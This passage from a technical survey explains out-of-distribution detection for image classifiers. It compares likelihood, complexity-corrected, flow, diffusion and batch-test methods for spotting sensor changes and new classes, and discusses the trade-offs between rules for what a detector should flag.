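Another approach is to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training images and flag inputs where it is low. A normalising flow does this with a reversible network $f$ that turns an image into a list $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ so that the lists from training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log density of an image is then

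$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_Z(f(x)) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Higher means more familiar. Researchers call this the log-likelihood and often report it in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$ for an image with $d$ values, where lower means more familiar.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this score can fail badly. Glow, a flow they trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 on the house numbers in SVHN, which it had never seen. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the log density of the house numbers was about 2,300 nats higher, where one nat is a factor of $e$ in density. A single-colour image had a higher density still,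 at 0.589 bits per dimension.

The failure also occurred with other datasets and models. A flow trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.958). A VAE and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

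The researchers first suspected the stretching term, which was much higher for the house numbers. They rebuilt Glow so that this term was the same for every image, but the house numbers still had the higher likelihood. The researchers then approximated the likelihood gap from the means and variances of the two datasets. The average pixel values were similar, but the house numbers varied less in all three colour channels, with a total variance about 18% lower. For the rebuilt flow, the approximation gives a higher likelihood to the less varied dataset whatever the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it was consistent with a direct test, in which moving every pixel closer to mid-grey, as a low-contrast sensor might, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

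### Why a smoother image can have a higher density

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, shows the same effect without a neural network. Its log density is

$$\ln p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}.$$

The log density varies between images only through the squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$. This is the sum of 3,072 squared values that each average 1, so a typical sample has a squared length of about 3,072. The mean image has a squared length of 0, so its log density is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than a typical sample's.

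Suppose a camera replaces every 2 × 2 block of independent values with their average. Averaging four values divides the variance by four, so the squared length falls to about 3,072/4 = 768. The table compares this with added noise.

| Image | Average squared length | Log density compared with a typical sample, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean image | 0 | +1,536 |
| Half the standard deviation | 768 | +1,152 |
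| Typical sample | 3,072 | 0 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 added | 3,840 | −384 |

A detector that flags low density would catch the noisy images and accept all the smoothed ones.

The Gaussian almost never produces samples near its mean image. Density is probability per unit of volume, and very little volume lies near the mean. The region within half the typical distance of the mean has only $2^{-3072}$ of the volume of the region within the full distance. Nearly all samples therefore lie close to a shell of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$.

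Neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values, so fine texture varies much less than large shapes. In a Gaussian model of such images, a pattern with variance $\lambda$ and value $v$ contributes $-v^2/(2\lambda)$ to the log density. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 lowers this contribution by an average of 0.5 nats for a texture pattern with $\lambda = 0.01$, but by only 0.005 nats for a large shape with $\lambda = 1$. Removing the texture pattern raises the log density by an average of 0.5 nats. The log density is therefore very sensitive to added noise, but it rises when a lens, noise reduction or a smooth CT kernel removes texture.

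### Testing whether a likelihood is typical

One correction is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, score a group of $M$ images by

$$D_{\text{typ}} = \left|\, -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p(x_m) - \hat{H} \,\right|,$$

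where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training images. Higher means more unfamiliar. To set the threshold, they draw many groups of $M$ images at random from held-out familiar data, compute the score of each group and take the value that 99% of the scores fall below.

In the Gaussian example, this test works on single images. The log density of familiar samples has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{3072/2} \approx 39$ nats, so an increase of 1,152 nats from smoothing and a decrease of 384 nats from noise are both easy to detect.

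Likelihoods of real photographs vary much more, because a picture of a clear sky has a higher density than one of a hedge. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten, while flagging 1% of familiar groups. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images, 20% of groups of ten and 74% of groups of 25. A single image often gives this test too little evidence. The later description of batch tests covers the advantage of larger groups.

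Some shifts leave the average likelihood unchanged, so larger groups of inputs don't help detect them. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on celebrity faces gave nearly the same range of likelihoods to faces and to CIFAR-10 images. A change of sensor could have the same effect if it combined smoothing with noise. In the Gaussian example, averaging 2 × 2 blocks reduces the variance from 1 to 0.25, and adding independent noise with a variance of 0.75 brings it back to 1. The average log density is then unchanged, although three quarters of the variance is now noise.

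### Correcting for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged them to their original size. Each increase in smoothness raised the likelihood that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to the images. Across 12 datasets, the likelihood fell as the size of the losslessly compressed image rose, with a correlation below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that compressed size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as likelihood does.

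Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

$$D_{\text{comp}}(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A higher score means the image is more unfamiliar. The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio between the trained model and the compressor, which serves as a general model of all images. A familiar image should have a higher likelihood under the trained model than under the compressor. A single-colour image has a high density under the trained model, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so its score is still high.

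In principle, this corrects for both smoothing and noise. Suppose a model has learned that noise on a flat wall has a standard deviation of 4 levels, and an ideal compressor adapts to whatever noise the image contains. For Gaussian noise, the quantities change as follows, in bits per value.

| Noise in the new image | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
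| 2 levels | −0.54 | −1.00 | +0.46 |
| 4 levels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 levels | +2.16 | +1.00 | +1.16 |

The likelihood alone makes the smoother image look more familiar, while the corrected score rises in both directions. The correction may be weaker in practice because real compressors adapt less well than the ideal one.

Serrà and colleagues report the following AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

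| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other classes | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The correction handles pure noise and perfect smoothness, but a new camera produces neither, and these tests don't cover slightly noisier or smoother copies of familiar photographs. The AUROC in the last row should be close to 0.5, because those images are familiar. It is 0.618, so the score partly detects that an image was not in the training set, which probably inflates the other figures too. With PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN, the correction lowered the AUROC for a set of varied everyday photographs from 0.642 to 0.589.

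Viviers and colleagues ran the closest test on mild changes, applying the same correction to a VAE called VAE-FRL. Its AUROC averaged only 57.2% over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. VAE-FRL is designed to focus on an image's content, so the low score may be due more to the model than to the correction.

### CovariateFlow

Viviers and colleagues designed a detector, CovariateFlow, specifically for covariate shift. It first blurs the image with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide to get the low-frequency part $x_L$, then subtracts this from the original to get the high-frequency part $x_H = x - x_L$. For example, a simple filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a row of pixels with values 100, 100, 108, 100 and 100 into 100, 102, 104, 102 and 100, which leaves a high-frequency part of 0, −2, 4, −2 and 0.

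A normalising flow then estimates $p(x_H \mid x_L)$, the density of the fine detail given the blurred image. Sensor noise depends on brightness, and the flow can learn that an amount of noise that is normal in a bright area is too much for a dark one. It doesn't have to model which objects appear in the picture. The network is small, with about 946,000 adjustable weights.

Separating the frequencies doesn't fix the likelihood's preference for smooth images. CovariateFlow therefore combines the likelihood with the length of its gradient, $G(x) = \lVert \nabla_x \ln p \rVert$, which measures how quickly the likelihood changes when the pixels change. The normalised score distance adds the two deviations from normal:

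$$D_{\text{NSD}}(x) = \left|\frac{\ln p - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{G(x) - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}\right|.$$

Here $\ln p$ is the log density from the flow, and each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a mean and standard deviation over familiar images. A higher score means the image is more unfamiliar. An image scores 5 if its log density is 3 standard deviations above average and its gradient is 2 below, or if its log density is 3 below and its gradient is 2 above.

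The researchers trained the detectors only on clean images and tested them on the 19 corruptions in CIFAR10-C, each at five severities. The table shows the AUROC in per cent at the lowest and highest severities for three corruptions, and the average over all corruptions and severities.

| Detector | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 64.2 to 97.9 | 43.0 to 10.2 | 23.8 to 0.0 | 48.9 |
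| Glow, likelihood | 100 to 100 | 44.3 to 5.2 | 39.2 to 2.2 | 57.7 |
| Glow, gradient | 0.0 to 0.5 | 55.4 to 85.5 | 60.4 to 91.2 | 41.6 |
| Glow, normalised score distance | 100 to 100 | 48.7 to 82.0 | 49.6 to 91.0 | 69.3 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 100 to 100 | 42.1 to 4.4 | 31.2 to 0.5 | 58.3 |
| CovariateFlow, normalised score distance | 99.5 to 99.8 | 50.1 to 89.4 | 55.3 to 95.9 | 74.9 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 75.6 to 99.6 | 48.7 to 95.1 | 48.2 to 45.0 | 67.5 |

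Likelihood detects noise perfectly but ranks blurred images in the wrong direction, while the gradient score does the opposite. An AUROC near 0 means the score still separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction, so measuring deviation in both directions recovers the information.

More of the improvement comes from the combined score than from separating frequencies. Switching Glow from likelihood to the combined score raised its average by 11.6 points, and replacing Glow with CovariateFlow added another 5.6. On ImageNet200-C, which has 15 corruptions of larger images, CovariateFlow averaged 72.3% and Glow 64.5% with the combined score. With likelihood alone, CovariateFlow did worse than Glow (25.5% against 36.2%).

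These averages are modest for a monitor that checks one image at a time. FPR95 was about 60% on both datasets. At the mildest blur, CovariateFlow did no better than chance, so it could miss images from a device with slightly stronger smoothing.

All these corruptions come from software, so the results don't show how well CovariateFlow would detect a real change of camera. The test images are also only 32 or 64 pixels wide. Viviers and colleagues point out that resizing can greatly alter an image's fine detail, so a detector of this kind should examine the image before any resizing. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the flow, which takes extra time and memory.

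### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise to each image, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

A detector can add some noise to an input, have the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. A larger difference means a more unfamiliar input. In the table above, the comparison combines the squared difference between pixels with LPIPS, which measures the difference between the features another network extracts from the two images.

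Unlike the VAE, this detector catches strong blur as well as strong noise, probably because the model restores sharp texture where the blurred input had none, which increases the difference. But its AUROC for contrast stayed slightly below 50%. Viviers and colleagues suggest this is because the model determines colours earlier in generation than the point where the detector starts it.

The starting point matters because a diffusion model forms large shapes first and fine detail last. The detector in the table added only the first 20 of 1,000 steps of noise, so the model had to rebuild little more than fine detail. With more noise, the model also has to rebuild larger shapes and gets them wrong even in familiar images, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to distinguish. A version that started from step 150 and used only LPIPS averaged 63.1%, compared with 67.5% for the detector in the table.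 It detected the strongest blur slightly better (98.8%) but the strongest noise much less well (73.5%).

Diffusion models can also estimate likelihoods, but these estimates have the same weakness as those from flows. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood terms from low-noise steps, and proposes a likelihood ratio that corrects for this.

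### Finding unfamiliar regions during reconstruction

CT and MRI scanners compute an image from indirect measurements $y$. A diffusion model can help reconstruct the image when the measurements are incomplete. At each step, the model makes the image look more like its training images, and a second adjustment brings the image closer to agreement with $y$.

Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *KLIP*, use the size of that second adjustment as a score. If the patient's anatomy is familiar, the diffusion model already produces something close to the measurements. If there is a tumour and the model has learned only from healthy patients, the measurements have to pull the image further. For a block $B$ of the image, the score is

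$$\text{KLIP}(B) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert g(t)\, s(x_t, y, t)|_B \rVert^2\,\right] dt,$$

where $s$ is the adjustment towards the measurements, $g(t)$ sets the amount of random noise at step $t$, and the expectation is an average over several reconstructions. Higher means more unfamiliar. Over the whole image and all the steps, this estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the measurements have moved the model's distribution of possible images. Using small blocks stops a small tumour from being averaged away, and choosing a range of steps focuses the score on features of a certain size.

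The researchers trained a diffusion model on abdominal CT scans of healthy people and added synthetic liver tumours to 100 test images. They simulated measurements from only 24 angles. KLIP separated images with and without tumours with an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.602 for the divergence over the whole image and 0.535 for likelihood. Within the images with tumours, it separated tumour regions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.878. KLIP added about 2% to the time needed for eight reconstructions.

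The result depends heavily on the settings and the diffusion model. The researchers chose the block size and range of steps using artificial stars pasted into the same scans. Tuning on tumours instead raised the AUROC for whole images with tumours to 0.87 but lowered it for stars from 0.86 to 0.68. With a different diffusion model and the original settings, KLIP was almost no better than chance at identifying images with tumours (0.502), although it could still locate the tumours to some extent (0.732).

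Kheirandish and colleagues did not test KLIP on a change of scanner or camera. Their closest experiment used blurred photographs of faces with added scars. They gave the reconstruction program the wrong blur width, as if its description of the camera were inaccurate, and measured how well KLIP still located the scars. The AUROC was 0.904 with the correct width of 9, about 0.90 with widths of 7 and 11, and 0.809 with a width of 3. This shows that KLIP tolerates some error in the description of the device, but the researchers did not measure whether it could detect that error. They also simulated every measurement from a known formula, whereas a real scanner's measuring process is never known exactly.

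## Whether to flag an input when only the sensor has changed

Viviers and colleagues designed CovariateFlow to detect changes in noise and sharpness, while Lee and colleagues designed DART to find new classes despite such changes. If a noisy new camera photographs a dog, and "dog" is one of the classifier's classes, CovariateFlow should flag the picture and DART should accept it. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compare three rules for what a monitor flags: every departure from the training data (the strict rule), only new classes (the new-class rule), or whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong (the error rule).

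### The case for each rule

The strict rule is the cautious choice. Developers measure accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, so their results are no evidence about a device that the test left out. The retinal model described earlier gave wrong referrals for 46.6% of patients on an unfamiliar scanner, and a clinic without confirmed diagnoses could not have measured that error rate. Dario and colleagues note that several safety authorities, including EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, stress the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These authorities also recommend collecting training data that represent the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system should work. An input that meets those conditions but looks unlike the training data therefore shows that the training data have a gap, even if the model answers correctly. The strict rule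 also doesn't depend on the classifier, so a test set sorted into familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays valid after the developer retrains the model.

One argument for the new-class rule is that a dog photographed by a new camera still has a correct label on the classifier's list, whereas an animal of an unknown class does not. Another is that engineers work hard to make classifiers robust to new devices, and a monitor that rejected every picture from those devices would waste that effort. Researchers call the task of flagging new classes but not new sensors full-spectrum OOD detection, as in the title of *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

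Existing detectors do poorly when they must accept familiar classes in altered images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, compares ordinary tests with full-spectrum ones, which add this requirement. The AUROC of MOS, a method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, fell the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the problem to detectors that fit the look of the training images too closely and neglect their meaning.

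The error rule begins with what a monitor is for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = y(x)\},$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else, whatever made the input difficult.

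Guérin and colleagues argue that the boundary of the training distribution is too vague to serve as a target. They brightened small photographs by increasing amounts, and a ResNet-34 classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No factor clearly marks the point where the photographs become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every photograph brightened by a factor of 2 or more would discard about four right answers for each wrong one at factor 2. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense, so only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

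Averly and Chao treat the other two rules as special cases of the error rule. The strict rule flags the same inputs as the error rule if the classifier is always right on familiar inputs and always wrong on shifted ones. The new-class rule does so if the classifier is always right on both. Where real classifiers fall between these two cases depends on the model and the device.

### How each rule scores the same detector

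Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 images. Its old camera took 600 of them, all of known classes, and the classifier gets 570 right. A new camera took 300 images of known classes, and the classifier gets 240 right. The other 100 show new classes, so the classifier gets them all wrong. The table gives the number of images a detector flags in each group.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
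| **Familiar input** | 20 of 570 | 15 of 30 |
| **Unfamiliar input** | New camera: 60 of 240 | New camera: 40 of 60; new classes: 80 of 100 |

Under all three rules, the detector should accept inputs in the top-left cell and flag the new classes. The rules differ on everything else, so the same 215 flags get three different scores.

| Rule | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 180 of 400 (45%) | 35 of 600 (6%) |
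| New-class | 80 of 100 (80%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Error | 135 of 190 (71%) | 80 of 810 (10%) |

Suppose an engineer makes the detector more sensitive to the change of camera, so that it flags all 300 images from the new one. Under the strict rule, the detector improves greatly, because it now catches 95% of what it should and raises no extra false alarms. Under the new-class rule, it catches nothing more and its false-alarm rate rises to 37%. Under the error rule, the share of errors it catches rises to 82%, but it also rejects 32% of the right answers.

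Guérin and colleagues tested whether monitors that do well under the strict rule also do well under the error rule. They paired each of three collections of familiar photographs with nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three sets of images from new classes, three software alterations (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an image meant to cause an error. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 test cases. They scored six monitors and a hypothetical one that identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

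The researchers conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. They also found that monitors improved when fitted only to training images that the classifier got right. A misread training image probably has features unlike those of its class, so including it teaches the monitor to accept unusual features.

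Averly and Chao ran a similar comparison with classifiers trained on ImageNet. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the classifier got right, instead of 95% of all familiar images. The classifier's mistakes tend to have lower scores than its right answers, so this makes the threshold stricter. It rejects more images from new classes while still accepting 95% of the right answers.

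No detector was best at everything. The best detector of new classes was often not the best at finding the classifier's errors, and MSP often beat newer scores at finding errors on both familiar and shifted images. Errors on shifted images were easier to detect when the classifier was more robust, so a monitor is less help with the fragile classifiers that most need one.

The error rule also has weaknesses. If a photograph is so dark that the classifier is practically guessing between two classes, it will be right about half the time. A perfect monitor would have to accept the photographs it classified correctly and flag the rest, although nothing in the pixels distinguishes the two groups. The correct verdicts also change whenever the developer updates the classifier. Guérin and colleagues reply that errors are easy to count because labelled datasets exist. They exist for benchmarks, but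 not for a scanner that a hospital has just installed.

### Detectors on photographs from a real camera

Baek and colleagues examined the dispute using ImageNet-ES, their photographs of a screen taken at many camera settings. They computed scores from EfficientNet-B0 for three groups of images: the familiar originals, pictures of textures that belong to none of the classes, and the camera photographs of familiar classes. The scores clearly separated the originals from the textures, but those for the photographs spread across the whole range between the two. A detector that treated all the photographs as familiar, or all as unfamiliar, would therefore make many errors.

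The researchers then applied the error rule and compared five detectors over 54 conditions: 27 manual camera settings, each with the room lights on and off. For each condition, they averaged the classifier's accuracy and the detector's score over 1,000 photographs, with higher scores meaning more familiar. A useful score should rise with accuracy. The MSP and ODIN scores came fairly close to doing so, while the ASH, ReAct and ViM scores followed accuracy less well. ViM's score rose steeply as accuracy approached zero, so it gave some of the least readable photographs the highest familiarity scores.

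The ranking was different for new classes, with ViM doing better than the other four detectors on five collections of unfamiliar objects and textures. Baek and colleagues suggest that recent detector development may have favoured new classes at the expense of covariate shift. The five detectors date from 2016 (MSP) to 2022 (ViM and ASH), so the comparison doesn't cover later designs.

They attribute ViM's errors to features in the degraded photographs that it cannot recognise because they were absent from training. ViM's formula suggests one way these errors could arise. ViM flags an image when a large part of its features lies outside the usual directions of variation. A nearly black photograph may produce little activity in the network, which leaves all its features small, including the part outside those directions. The table continues the earlier example, in which ViM multiplies the length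 $r$ of this unusual part by 2.5 to make an additional logit.

| Image | Logits | $r$ | ViM score (higher is more unfamiliar) | MSP (higher is more familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 5, 1, 0 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Nearly black scan | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

ViM gives the black scan a slightly higher familiarity score than the clear one, while MSP drops sharply for the black scan because its logits are close together. Müller and Hein found a fault similar to ViM's in the Mahalanobis distance, which scored images with short feature vectors as familiar. A bright, noisy photograph might produce a large $r$, and ViM would then flag it.

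Baek and colleagues also calculated an F1 score at each setting, counting a success when the detector accepts an input that the classifier gets right. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently scored higher than ViM and ASH. These scores can be used to compare detectors at one setting but not to compare one detector across settings, because F1 depends on the classifier's accuracy. A detector that accepts every input scores 0.95 if the classifier is right 90% of the time and 0.18 if it is right 10% of the time.

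### When the colour of an artefact decides whether a detector finds it

The strict rule assumes that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports many cases where the opposite happens. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts and often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

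The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that did contain ink or charts, grouped by whether the ink or chart was similar in colour to a lesion. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across the ink and chart tests, detectors based on internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the colour was unlike a lesion's, while those based mainly on the network's output lost 1.5.

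Missing these artefacts mattered because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink than on clean ones, and 9 points lower with black ink.

The same pattern appeared in an industrial dataset. The networks had learned to recognise defects in pills and metal nuts, and the unfamiliar images contained ink. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Pills, similar colour | Pills, different colour | Nuts, similar colour | Nuts, different colour |
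|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 93.3 | 86.2 | 71.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 71.9 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 58.3 |
| MSP | 78.5 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| ReAct | 83.7 | 80.0 | 59.4 | 45.9 |

KNN tended to rank nuts marked with ink of a different colour as more familiar than clean nuts. But there were only 18 inked pills and 16 inked nuts, so the individual figures are uncertain. They also come from the best settings for each method, which a developer couldn't identify without examples of the ink.

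Two controls suggest that colour itself causes the effect. When the researchers recoloured the charts in the skin photographs without changing their texture, most detectors still did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. For chest X-rays, they trained one set of networks to recognise enlarged hearts in ordinary images, where the heart is bright, and another in images with the heart darkened. They then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better with the first set of networks and dark squares better with the second. AUROC differed between the extremes of brightness by an average of 6.31% for the first set and 4.28% for the second.

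Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to how the features vary. Changes in an artefact's colour tended to move the features along directions in which familiar images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so a larger shift can look more ordinary than a smaller one. For example, a shift of 6 units in a direction with a variance of 36 adds 1 to the distance, while a shift of 2 units in a direction with a variance of 1 adds 4.

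To counter this, the researchers used the charts to find the five feature directions most sensitive to colour, then removed them before testing on ink. This narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. Training with random colour changes was less reliable. Strong changes cut KNN's gap on ink from 15.5 to 10.3 points but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

Anthony and colleagues chose ink marks, which are not a change of sensor, partly because a file's metadata can reveal a new device but not a pen mark. A new scanner that changes colours could still go undetected, as ink marks can, if familiar images already vary in the same direction.

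### Finding new classes while the conditions change

DART follows the new-class rule. It scores each image by its distances from two running averages, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues base the method on three assumptions about the stream of images. The first is that a change of conditions affects familiar and unfamiliar images alike, as fog affects every vehicle on a road. The second is that the setting limits what can appear, so a car's camera may record an unknown kind of vehicle but not a medical scan. The third is that the unfamiliar images within a short period resemble each other enough for a single average to represent them.

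If these assumptions hold, the two groups move together as conditions change, and the line between their averages still separates them. On strongly corrupted ImageNet photographs, DART accepted 19.2% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 59.3% for ODIN, the next best method. It did much worse on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images, accepting 68.9% of them. On smaller photographs, DART's AUROC was 77.7%, below the 83.6% of OODD, which also updates itself during use but needs stored training data.

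The researchers tested the third assumption by mixing sources of unfamiliar images. With two sources in each batch, the AUROC stayed above 91%, but with all five it fell to 68.1%. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice. A road camera may well capture only a narrow range of unfamiliar images, but a website that accepts uploads from anyone could receive all five kinds at once.

The averages can also become reversed. DART sorts its first batch by MSP, so if the corruption makes MSP unreliable, the "familiar" average can settle among the unfamiliar images, and later updates reinforce the mistake. To correct this, DART compares its averages with a fresh MSP-based estimate at regular intervals and swaps them if they appear reversed. Without this check, performance collapsed in a test with shot noise.

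DART gives no warning when a sensor change has made the classifier unreliable. If noise reduces accuracy on images of known classes to 30%, a detector that works perfectly under the new-class rule still accepts all of those images, and the classifier mislabels 70% of them. An operator who uses DART needs another way to check whether the classifier still works.

### The argument that classifier-based scores measure the wrong thing

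Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to all scores based on a classifier's features or logits. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training images. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution, and the researchers argue that no change to the formulas can fix this.

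The problem starts in training, when a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

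To estimate how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new examples of each. They repeated this with four ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets. Training on unfamiliar images gave the classifier an unfair advantage, but it still could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from the familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one missed.

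A second experiment examined features that the network has learned but the detector cannot pick out. The researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the features, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

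Logits also reflect uncertainty about the label, which is different from unfamiliarity. A classifier should give an uncertain prediction for a familiar scan on the border between two grades of disease, but it may confidently label an aeroplane with a few dog-like features as "dog". Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models, more training data and training on outlying examples do not fix this mismatch.

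Supporters of the error rule can answer part of this by arguing that if a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong answers, uncertainty about the label is relevant, so flagging the borderline scan is useful even though the scan is familiar. Averly and Chao's results support this, since MSP did well at finding errors. The argument doesn't help with the aeroplane, which is unfamiliar and misclassified but confidently labelled. A monitor should flag it under all three rules.

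Lee and colleagues found that, even under strong corruption, the features usually contained a direction separating familiar from unfamiliar images, and that DART could often find it from the unlabelled stream. This fits Li and colleagues' second experiment, in which detection improved once they had unfamiliar images to work with. The finding weakens the claim that the features are useless, but also confirms that training data alone may not show which features matter.

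A classifier that has successfully learned to ignore differences between scanners may keep little information about which scanner took an image. TITAN behaved this way in the pathology tests by Chai and colleagues, so a detector using its embeddings would probably miss a change between any two of the three scanners tested. A hospital that follows the strict rule would have to look for the change in the file header or in the image itself.

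## Detecting a sensor change from many inputs

A new scanner affects every image it produces, so a hospital can look for the change by comparing a batch of recent images with a batch of older ones.

### Why a batch reveals what one image cannot

Suppose a score, such as an image's estimated noise or one of the OOD scores described earlier, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on images from the old camera, and a new camera raises the mean by 0.2. A threshold that flags 5% of the old camera's images flags only 7% of the new camera's, and the AUROC is 0.56, barely better than chance.

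The average of $n$ independent scores varies much less than a single score, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives the z-value:

$$z = \frac{0.2}{1/\sqrt{n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}.$$

With 400 images, $z$ is 4. An unchanged camera would produce an average that high about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes the developer knows the old mean exactly. If the developer must estimate it from another 400 images, $z$ falls to 2.8.

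Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so their scores are not independent. If the scores of frames $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information about the mean as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent images. With $\rho = 0.9$, 400 frames carry about as much information as 21 independent images, and the expected $z$ is only 0.9. A program that ignores the correlation will also raise false alarms, calculating a $z$ above 4 for about 18% of batches from an unchanged camera because some scenes have high scores.

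Spacing the frames out solves this, but collecting them takes longer. Frames 50 steps apart have a correlation below 0.01, so 400 of them are almost independent. A camera that records 20 frames a second takes about 17 minutes to collect that many.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares two sets of data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level $\alpha$, often 0.05.

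Such tests work well on single numbers but poorly on raw images, because even a small image has thousands of values, most of which a new sensor may hardly affect. Developers therefore first reduce each image to a short list of features, such as its coordinates along the directions in which training images vary most, an autoencoder's compressed representation, or the deployed classifier's softmax values. Any reduction can discard the change. For example, if a new camera alters colours that the classifier ignores, the softmax values stay the same.

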